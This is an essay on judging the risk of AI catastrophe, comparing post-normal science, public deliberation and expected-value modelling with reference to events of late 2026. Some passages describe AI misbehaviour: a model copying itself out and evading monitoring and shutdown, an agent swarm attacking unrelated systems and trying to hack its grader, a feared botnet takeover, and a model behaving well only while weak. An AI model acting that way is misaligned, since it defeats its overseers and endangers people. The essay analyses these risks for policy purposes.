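# Post-Normal Science, Public Deliberation and Expected-Value Modelling as Ways to Judge the Risk of AI Catastrophe

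## Two ways to judge an uncertain catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control. None has happened, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Companies and governments still have to decide which AI systems to build and release, and there are two broad schools of thought about how. One school, which includes risk modellers and many longtermists, wants to assign explicit probabilities and weigh the outcomes. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. The other school wants a wider public to check the experts' advice and deliberate about what to do. It draws much of its thinking from post-normal science, an approach to using science in policy when facts are uncertain, values in dispute,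 stakes high and decisions urgent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a decision of this kind in November 2026. It had planned to start pretraining its next model that month but postponed the start by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons. The company wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and better alignment, meaning a closer match between what the model does and what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

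Amodei announced the delay in an essay on 30 November. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The forecasters thought the essay as a whole was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. They favoured pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek a deal with China.

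Suppose a company has finished such a model and must decide whether to release it. Some experts think it could cause a catastrophe, while others think it is safe.

### How a modeller would approach the release

A modeller would build a risk model by breaking the catastrophe into steps. For a loss of control, the steps might be that the AI model can copy itself out of the company's computers, that it tries to, that the company's monitoring misses the attempt, and that nobody can shut the copies down. The modeller gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

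Suppose a worried expert gives the four steps probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 1%. A sceptic agrees about the first and last steps but gives the middle two 2% each, and gets 0.01%. Their results differ by a factor of 100 because they disagree by a factor of 10 on each of the two middle steps.

The modeller then compares the options by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a release without disaster is worth 100 units of benefit, or 90 if it is delayed by six months, and that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20,000. Suppose also that six months of safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe tenfold. For the worried expert, releasing now has an expected value of (0.99 × 100) − (0.01 × 20,000), or −101. Waiting has an expected value of (0.999 × 90) − (0.001 × 20,000), or about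 70.

| | Chance of catastrophe if released now | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 1% | −101 | 70 |
| Sceptic | 0.01% | 98 | 90 |

So the worried expert waits and the sceptic releases. The two options are equally good when the chance of catastrophe from an immediate release is about 1 in 1,800. To settle on a decision, the experts only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold, not on its exact value.

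The break-even probability depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, though. If a catastrophe counts as ten times worse, a loss of 200,000, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 18,000. The sceptic, whose estimate is 1 in 10,000, should now wait as well, even though the sceptic's probabilities haven't changed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair objection to anyone who quotes a single probability of doom as if it were fixed, but it doesn't affect the calculation above, in which waiting also changes the odds. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly the odds improve. In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent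 it on alignment. Lifland's group thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the group concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement.

### How an assembly would approach it

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. Organisers typically balance the group by traits such as age, sex, region and education. Members hear evidence, question experts who disagree with one another, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

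An assembly considering this release would hear the worried expert and the sceptic, and might well ask for their numbers. But its members could also ask who receives the 100 units of benefit, who bears the loss, and why the company has offered only two options. They could ask the sceptic what evidence would change the 2%. A member who has run a hospital's computers might point out a harm missing from the model.

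The assembly ends by making recommendations and giving reasons for them, and it doesn't have to state a probability. It might say that the company may release the model once outside testers have confirmed that the monitoring works, and that the company must pay for any damage. Some members may reject the whole trade because they think no private company has the right to take even a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, whatever the benefits. A modeller could try to represent this view as a very large loss, or as a limit that no benefit can outweigh, but somebody would still have to choose the loss or the limit.

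### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech, and in the phrase "AI risk", "risk" means any chance of harm. Writers on decision-making often use the word more narrowly, for cases where people know both the possible outcomes and their odds. Roulette is the standard example, and life insurance comes close because insurers have records of millions of deaths.

Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not the odds. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses a 2026 case that it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. It describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People can describe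 that outcome but cannot look up its probability.

Ignorance means not knowing what the possible outcomes are. An expected-value model omits any outcome the modeller has not thought of, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. An assembly can also miss outcomes, though a larger and more varied group may be more likely to notice them.

When there is no frequency data, a modeller can use a credence, which is a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes something. An expert with a 1% credence in catastrophe is as confident of it as of drawing the only black ball at random from an urn of a hundred. Two well-informed people can hold different credences about the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake. If they disagreed about a roulette wheel, a few thousand spins would show who was closer, but nobody would be left after human extinction to check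 their forecasts.

The hardest cases involve deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The release decision involves all three disagreements. Experts disagree about the model because some think a delay by one company makes the world safer, while others think it lets a less careful rival take the lead. The worried expert and the sceptic give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. People also disagree about how much harm is worth accepting for the benefits of AI, which more data alone will not settle.

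### Who decides in late 2026

In the United States, the company that builds a model largely decides whether to train and release it. Each leading developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it. The framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it intends to add when a model has them. Outsiders have some influence. The European Union, for example, has a Code of Practice that asks developers to model such risks. But *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026, written with Audrey Tang) notes that evaluators brought in by the labs still use thresholds the labs define, and proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI instead.

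In the autumn of 2026 the heads of these companies began to say publicly that development was going too fast. Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace, mainly because AI had become so good at building the next generation of AI that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as some banks have regulators working inside them. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wrote that society must have a say and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. According to Landemore and Tang, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within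 hours and made the same pledge about evaluators.

On 29 September, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed what the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order of the same day that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI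 standards*, 2026). Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Two further statements came on 30 November. Amodei's second essay outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
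- a wider pacing of frontier AI

Amodei still called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment, but Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, says it is imperative both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick for limits across the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls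 for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the OpenAI statement also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This seems too harsh, because a threshold with conditions attached is a limit of a sort, though how much it restrains developers depends on who sets it and who checks the safeguards.

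Critics of these arrangements complain that the public has no part in them. In the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Altman's view that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and their own agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and also criticises the government. Before the accord, Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. On Austin's reading, the accord lets the administration approve the cooperation it likes and threaten to use competition law against any that slows development.

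OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say it is modelled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin replies that self-regulation works for brokerage firms because a government agency oversees it, and that the new authority has no such oversight.

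Austin also cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slow AI down. The polls are good evidence that many people would choose differently from the companies and the administration, but weaker evidence of what an assembly would recommend, because poll respondents have not usually spent days hearing from both sides.

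### The positions and the questions between them

Advocates of post-normal science hold that, in conditions like these, everyone with a stake in the issue, including affected lay people, should judge the quality of expert advice. They call this group the extended peer community. Supporters of citizens' assemblies make a related democratic case. Longtermists and risk modellers answer that such decisions need explicit probabilities and weighed outcomes, however rough. Others would combine the two approaches in an analytic-deliberative process, in which affected parties and analysts together frame, carry out and interpret a risk analysis.

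Five questions divide them:

1. Are estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe reliable enough to guide decisions?
2. Can citizens judge risks as technical and as speculative as these?
3. Who should set the level of risk above which a company may not go ahead?
4. Who speaks for future people, who cannot sit in an assembly or answer a modeller's survey?
5. Can public participation survive the speed of AI development, the secrecy around it, and capture, meaning control of a public process by the interests it was meant to check?

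## Post-normal science and the extended peer community

The phrase about uncertain facts, disputed values, high stakes and urgent decisions comes from *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), by the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz. They were thinking of pollution, industrial hazards and climate change. They took the word "normal" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "normal science" to mean the routine puzzle-solving researchers do between scientific revolutions, while they agree about which problems matter and which methods count. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this way of working had succeeded in the laboratory, but they didn't think it could settle how a harbour city should prepare for a rise in sea level that nobody can forecast precisely.

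Computer models of risk were one of Funtowicz and Ravetz's main targets. The inputs to many studies of industrial risk, they wrote, "may simply be guesses collected from experts", and modellers could often compare the outputs only with other untestable models. The same criticism applies to estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system by multiplying four guessed probabilities. In *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, Ravetz (2006) later traced the whole theory back to a criticism of probabilistic risk analysis. He and Funtowicz described post-normal science as a complement to ordinary science, for problems that ordinary science cannot resolve alone, and did not propose abandoning models or specialists.

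### Two axes and three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz set out their theory in a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis measures systems uncertainties, meaning how hard it is to understand or manage a whole complex system rather than to find out a single fact. The vertical axis measures decision stakes, meaning all the parties' costs, benefits and value commitments in the issue. Two curves around the origin divide the space into three zones.

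| | Applied science | Professional consultancy | Post-normal science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Technical: standard routines deal with it | Methodological: it takes skilled judgement | Epistemological or ethical: it may border on ignorance |
| Purposes | Simple and fixed in advance | Those of a client | In conflict |
| Who checks the work | Specialists and users | Clients too | Everyone with a stake |
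| Example | Measuring a toxic chemical in a water supply | A safety engineer's study of a complex plant | Preparing a coast for sea-level rise |

The laboratory that measures the chemical can use standard statistics, and any competent laboratory should get the same result. Two good safety engineers may produce different hazard analyses of the same plant, and Funtowicz and Ravetz regard that disagreement as healthy. In the coastal case, the parties do not even agree on what the analysis is for, because protecting one district may mean abandoning another.

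A high value on either axis is enough to make an issue post-normal. Suppose a company holds confidential data about a hazard near its factory. The science may be simple, but once residents claim a right to know, the dispute is also about power. Journalists, lawyers and pressure groups then start to check the work. Funtowicz repeats the "either or both" rule in a later short guide.

The rule makes the category very wide. The well-known phrase joins its four conditions with "and", whereas the diagram needs only one of two axes, neither of which is urgency. On the diagram's looser reading, almost any bitter planning dispute would count. A sceptic's estimate that the chance of AI catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 would not make the release of a new model a matter for specialists, because the stakes are still high and the parties still disagree about them.

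Parts of one issue can also fall in different zones. Whether an AI model can copy itself out of a test environment is close to applied science, since testers can run trials and count the successes. Whether a company's monitoring is good enough takes a security engineer's judgement. The question of whether the company should release the model belongs in the post-normal zone, and its answer depends partly on the answers to the narrower questions.

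### Quality in place of truth

In ordinary research, scientists can leave a question open until the evidence settles it. When a decision has to come first, people may not be able to find out in time whether the advice is true, but they can still ask whether it is good enough for its intended use. In *The worth of a songbird*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) therefore made quality, rather than truth, the organising principle of post-normal science. Funtowicz called this aim fitness for purpose in a 2025 talk on public health, summarised by the European Union's disease-control agency (ECDC, 2025).

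Funtowicz and Ravetz's worked example was an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus of what a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the American economy. His table had eleven entries. Five were precise figures, such as a loss of $1.65 billion from energy demand, five had no figure, and the entry for farms ranged from a loss of $10.6 billion to a gain of $9.7 billion. Nordhaus added the middle of the farm range to the five precise figures and got a loss of 0.26% of national income. He then allowed, on "an informed hunch", that the true figure might be nearer 2%. Funtowicz and Ravetz questioned why he had given the first estimate to two decimal places.

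They also tried to correct Nordhaus's addition but mistakenly counted a $1.16 billion gain from space heating as a loss. Their main point still holds. With the full range for farms, the total runs from a loss of about 0.7% to a gain of about 0.2%, excluding the five items left blank. Nordhaus was open about his caveats, but a reader in government would probably remember the 0.26%. The two philosophers devised a notation, NUSAP, to show such weaknesses beside the number. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) describes sensitivity auditing, a related check on the assumptions behind models.

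A reviewer should check more than the arithmetic. Funtowicz and Ravetz list the process, the product, the person and the purpose. When an AI company reports that its new model is safe to release, a reviewer of the process asks how the testers tried to make the model misbehave, and for how long. A reviewer of the product asks whether the result holds where people will use the model. Funtowicz and Ravetz warn that an average reading for a pollutant can hide dangerous peaks. An average failure rate can likewise hide a rare disastrous failure. A reviewer of the person asks who employs the testers and what happens to them if they find a problem. A reviewer of the purpose asks whether the company ran the tests to learn whether the model was dangerous, or to clear it for a launch date that the company had already chosen.

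Specialists are the best judges of a study's process, and users can often judge its product, but when the parties' purposes conflict, no party can vouch for the study's purpose on behalf of the others. This is the main reason Funtowicz and Ravetz bring everyone with a stake into the review, as an extended peer community.

AI safety researchers have begun to write their own quality rules. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes radical transparency, adversarial verification and explicit registers of uncertainty. It also requires a safety margin under worst-case uncertainty, a criterion that Kuhn's scientists didn't need. Such rules would catch many of the faults in the Nordhaus table, but they mostly concern process and product, which researchers can check in each other's work. Researchers who share an employer and ambitions are less well placed to question each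 other's purpose.

### What lay people are said to add

Lyme disease is the clearest example in Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1993 paper. Local people were the first to notice a pattern in a set of vague symptoms, which turned out to be caused by a previously unknown tick-borne disease. Researchers call it popular epidemiology when residents investigate illness in their own area. The residents' evidence includes anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official information, which Funtowicz and Ravetz call "extended facts". One objection is that these residents lack theory and have an interest in the outcome. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they don't notice.

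Patients, carers and activists joined AIDS research that was already under way, and questioned which problems the researchers chose and how they judged treatments. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit in their 1993 article that this made it harder to run trials in which passive patients accept that some of them will get no treatment. They thought lay involvement was worthwhile anyway, because without it patients would depend entirely on the zeal of researchers, manufacturers and regulators.

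The parties to the dispute over lead in petrol eventually agreed that the danger to health was unacceptable, although nobody had conclusive environmental or epidemiological evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz use the case to show how an issue matures. In their account, open argument clarifies positions and prompts new research, the new facts make the professionals' work more effective, and a policy becomes possible before proof is complete. The case is better evidence that societies can act under uncertainty than that lay reviewers improved the science.

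Sea-level rise is the one case in which the harm lay mostly in the future. Human activity affects the sea through the biosphere and the climate, and every step is uncertain, yet rebuilding and resettlement have to start decades ahead. Here the public contributes mainly its values. A government that asks people to leave their homes because of a forecast needs them to accept the forecast's weaknesses and still think the sacrifice fair. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that in such a case the scientific facts are soft and the value commitments are hard, the reverse of the usual order. They also count future generations and other species among those with a stake.

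Funtowicz and Ravetz insist that the extended peer community is a form of enquiry and "not merely politics or public participation". Their argument is about error, and they say outright that it doesn't rest on democracy being good in general. They argue that a system that stifles criticism for long enough ends in disaster, and that people outside the profession will make criticisms that people inside it won't. That claim can be tested, and Lyme disease supports it. But in the cases they gave in 1993, the outsiders turned out to be right or at least useful, and they don't count the cases in which local suspicion led nowhere. Ravetz himself wrote in 2006 that the extended peer community was an "essentially political idea", and that the theory was approaching obsolescence and needed renewal.

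### Does AI catastrophe meet the four conditions?

In 2018, Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* called AI in general a "perfect example" of a post-normal puzzle. AI catastrophe is a narrower subject, and it fits some of the conditions for post-normal science better than others.

The facts about AI risk are uncertain, probably more so than in the 1993 cases. Scientists who disagreed about how far the sea would rise still agreed that warm water expands and ice melts. Experts on AI disagree about whether any mechanism would lead a model to resist its makers, as well as how likely that is. Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* describes the result as a "zero-infinity" problem, in which the probability may be close to zero and the damage close to infinite, so small changes in a guess greatly change the whole assessment.

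AI risk fits post-normal science's condition of disputed values less closely than it seems to, because hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. People do disagree about what to give up to make one less likely, and about who may run the risk on behalf of everyone else. Altman's remark about accepting some bad things is one position in that dispute. Another is that no private company should be allowed to take the risk, whatever the odds.

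The stakes are high even for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, because a needless delay would postpone the benefits of AI, such as cures or wealth.

Urgency is a difficult condition to apply to AI because the developers largely set the timetable, whereas the timetable for sea-level rise depends on the ocean. Anthropic moved one of its own deadlines by six weeks when it chose to. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents implies a deadline only months away, and *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) describes diplomacy as slow and fragmented while the technology speeds up. But a company that says there is no time for outside review may be describing a race that it helped to start, and an extended peer community would be entitled to ask whether the decision is as urgent as the company says. A single company's power to slow down is limited, however,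 if its rivals carry on.

### Post-normal science on AI since 2023

Funtowicz and his recent co-authors have written mainly about the environment and public health. Kovacic and Funtowicz's *Post-Normal Science* restates the theory with examples such as the disposal of radioactive waste at Sellafield in England and deforestation in the Amazon, and does not mention AI. De Marchi and Funtowicz's *Post-Normal Science and Citizen Science* uses a case from environmental health.

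The fullest application of post-normal science to AI comes from Amodio, a comparative lawyer at the University of Ferrara. Amodio thinks the four conditions fit AI strikingly well and that the European Union's AI Act ignores their implications. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, much as a manufacturer certifies a machine. Amodio objects that an AI system keeps changing after certification, and that a list of known risks cannot include harms nobody has thought of. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to technical standards, which companies have a large role in writing, so their priorities may become apparently neutral engineering rules.

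Amodio prefers the methods of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. To assess how ready a country is for AI, UNESCO sets up a steering committee with members from government, business, universities and civil society. It has piloted this method in a first group of 50 countries. Its separate ethical assessment of individual AI systems includes consulting the people they may affect. These procedures involve more kinds of reviewers, but that alone doesn't support the case for an extended peer community. The reviewers must also find something the experts missed, as the residents did with Lyme disease. Most of the harms Amodio lists are also ones people already experience, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs.

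The United Nations has chosen a more conventional body for its main scientific advice on AI. According to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, launched in 2025, will report every year on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.

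### Who knows anything about an event that has never happened?

Residents noticed Lyme disease because they were ill. No community has experienced human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so the extended peer community can't help judge these risks if it has to contribute experience of the harm itself.

People have experience of the steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe, such as a lapse in monitoring or a failed shutdown. Laboratory staff know whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts at night, and whether managers cut a test short to meet a launch date. An outside modeller who puts the chance of missed detection at 2% may be relying on a procedure that staff abandoned months ago. Laboratory staff probably have the most to add of all the affected insiders, though many are bound by confidentiality.

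Workers whose jobs have gone to AI can help judge whether an AI system could be shut down in practice. A former hospital dispatcher, for example, can say whether any remaining staff could run the service by hand. If nobody could, a manager might hesitate to switch off a misbehaving system even when the switch works.

Users most closely resemble the Lyme residents. By comparing notes on an AI agent's strange behaviour, they may find a pattern that no single report would reveal and that the company's tests missed. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* argues more generally that policy made without the people who live with its consequences will miss real harms. AI differs from the Lyme case, however, because the company usually has records of what its system did, so the users' advantage may be more their willingness to publish the facts than their access to them.

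All of this knowledge concerns existing systems. A resident who knows which streets flood today can guess fairly well which will flood when the sea is half a metre higher. Experience with today's AI may not carry over to a much more capable model in the same way, and could even mislead. If a model behaved well only while it was too weak to gain by behaving badly, years of satisfied users would be no evidence that a more capable model would behave well. Insiders can therefore correct a risk model's assumptions about monitoring, staffing and shutdown, but they have no special insight into whether a future system would try to escape.

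### Where the extension should stop

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) is the best-known argument for limiting who takes part in technical decisions. Collins and Evans accept that some people without formal qualifications are experts, and that officials have often ignored them. But they think other sociologists of science, in solving this "Problem of Legitimacy", created a "Problem of Extension", because without a boundary between experts and the public there is no reason to stop adding people to a technical decision. Opening the decision to everyone would probably lead to paralysis, but the public may refuse to accept a decision left to certified experts.

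Collins and Evans's solution is to treat expertise as something real that a person has or lacks. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction and write instead of "experience-based experts", who belong to small specialist groups. They re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose practical knowledge government scientists neglected after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers should have had a say in the technical work because they knew about sheep, while other members of the public had a right to a say only in the politics.

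AI catastrophe makes the problem especially hard, because Funtowicz and Ravetz admit everyone with a stake, and everyone alive has a stake in human extinction. Under Collins and Evans's test, the laboratory employee who knows that nobody reads the alerts would qualify, and perhaps the hospital dispatcher would too. A citizen chosen by lot would not, and could claim a place only on the basis of political rights. This division seems right for technical knowledge, but it gives up some of what the 1993 article promised, because most of the public would then be taking part in politics rather than as peers.

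Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and policy, disagreed in a reply, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that the public should take part because someone must challenge how officials and experts frame the question, and that extra expertise is only one reason for participation. Her point applies well to AI, because a citizen needs no technical training to ask why a company has left out the option of never building the model.

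Funtowicz and Ravetz saw part of the difficulty themselves. They wrote that some campaigners treat scientists as hired guns and want to suppress any data that doesn't help their side. They asked whether such people were legitimate members of an extended peer community, pointed out that traditional science has always had them too, and left the question of how to maintain quality for the future. South Africa's AIDS policy shows how much can depend on the answer. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki's government withheld antiretroviral drugs from pregnant women with HIV, and Mbeki could point to dissenting scientists who thought the drugs were poisonous. A theory that welcomes many perspectives needs a way to reject that one, and admitting "everyone with a stake" to the peer community doesn't provide it.

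Another weakness of post-normal science is its vagueness. John Turnpenny, Mavis Jones and Irene Lorenzoni reviewed the literature in 2011 and found people using the term to mean quite different things, from a cure for a lack of democracy to a route to sustainability. Karpinska (2021), in *Knowledge, Power, Uncertainty*, is harsher and sees the concept as an attempt by two scholars to build their own authority by imposing their own definition of science. That may be true of many successful theories, and it has little bearing on whether outside reviewers catch mistakes.

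### The charge of politicising science

Critics also say that post-normal science makes science political. If quality depends on dialogue and many perspectives are legitimate, a government or a company can dismiss an unwelcome finding as just one perspective. Kovacic and Funtowicz reply that science is already political. When leaders present a hard political choice as a technical puzzle, they can hide their values behind the experts, which gives people a reason to try to control those experts. Kovacic and Funtowicz add that accepting several legitimate descriptions of a problem does not make every claim about it equally good.

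The first half of this reply is convincing for AI. A threshold for "acceptable" danger in a company's safety framework looks like an engineering figure but contains a judgement about how much risk other people should bear. The second half is weaker, because Kovacic and Funtowicz describe good science as self-aware and open to revision but give no test to distinguish honest doubt from convenient doubt. In a discussion below Funtowicz's guide, David Wojick, who studies policy arguments, made the related point that the degree of uncertainty is often itself in dispute, since supporters of a policy say the science is certain enough and opponents disagree. An AI developer can dismiss the danger as too speculative to justify delaying a release, while a campaigner can use the same doubt to oppose the release because safety hasn't been established.

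Another reader of the guide, who had watched many efforts against poverty rise and fade, asked Funtowicz what he meant by the resolution of an issue. He answered that he meant a process, not a solution, and that some policy issues might not be soluble at all. His answer is candid, and it fits lead in petrol, where the argument went on for decades. It is less useful to a board or a regulator that must approve or block a model by a certain date. Extended review can expose a bad assumption or an option the company left out, but Funtowicz and Ravetz give no rule for making the decision if the parties still disagree on that date.

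## The longtermist case for expected-value reasoning

Unlike post-normal science, expected-value reasoning has a decision rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The rule doesn't settle whose estimates to use, but anyone who has estimates can apply it before the decision is due.

Longtermists worry most about existential catastrophes, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of control to AI would probably be another. Longtermists' concern rests on a value judgment that the deaths of everyone now alive would be only a small part of the loss from extinction, because the people who might have lived later would never exist.

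### From a vast future to a tiny cut in risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

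Bostrom also tried a much larger figure, 10⁵² lives, which allows for space settlement and conscious software. He gave it a 1% chance of being right and multiplied by a far smaller cut in risk. The forum post *Help me understand this expected value calculation* describes a failed attempt to reproduce his result. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times what he wrote. Because the error made his estimate too low, correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. But it is a reason for unease that such a large error makes no difference, because it means the conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the future.

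*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares longtermist projects with ordinary charity. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To beat that, a longtermist project needs lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many actions fade, but the effects of extinction wouldn't, because humans would not evolve again. A superintelligence might rule for just as long, since it could copy itself indefinitely.

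For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, and $100 would cut it by 1 in a trillion. They multiplied the reduction in risk by three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest, 10¹⁴, is ten billion people a century on Earth for a million years.

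| Lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

### Which premise carries the result

Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, every longtermist intervention that Greaves and MacAskill consider has a higher expected value than distributing bednets, because the future is so large. The 10²⁴ figure depends on small credences in enormous populations spread across space. Only AI safety still does better than bednets if the estimate is 10¹⁴ lives, and they acknowledge that it is the cause with no hard quantitative evidence behind it. The result then depends on their guess about what $1 billion spent on AI safety can achieve.

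The guess has a wide margin for error. On the lowest estimate, bednets would do more good only if $1 billion prevented fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the catastrophes, rather than the guessed 1 in 100. But this assumes that the money does more good than harm. Safety research might help companies build more capable AI sooner, and a vast future makes a small increase in risk matter as much as a small reduction. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think safety research at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity by force. They think ignorance of that kind should change people's estimates but not stop them from using expected-value reasoning. That is a reasonable reply, but whether the money raises or lowers the risk is still the hardest thing to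 estimate, and it matters most.

Greaves and MacAskill also count a life in a million years as equal to a life today, an assumption they call "near-essential". Discounting the future by 1% a year would make an endless series of equal centuries worth about as much as one undiscounted century, and would shrink the lowest estimate from 10¹⁴ lives to about 10¹⁰. The estimate for AI safety would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.01, which is worse than bednets. Most moral philosophers think it is wrong to care less about suffering merely because it comes later. Economists are more divided, and in one survey 38% of those who specialise in discounting agreed with the philosophers.

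Some people also deny that extinction wrongs those who would never be born. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an AI takeover need not leave the future empty. A superintelligence, or a dictator who used one, might rule over a huge population of people or conscious machines, and better AI safety work now could improve their lives.

### Why put a number on it?

The case for explicit probabilities holds whatever the size of the future, because people who act under uncertainty are betting, whether or not they state the odds. In the release decision described at the start, a board that accepted the given values and released at once would be acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 1,800. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly argues that people who try to influence the future decades ahead are already placing bets on it. But if a board released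 because it cared little about outsiders, its decision would reflect its priorities and wouldn't show how likely it thought a catastrophe was.

Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Carlsmith gives probabilities for the same reason, since two people who both call the risk from AI "significant" may have very different probabilities in mind.

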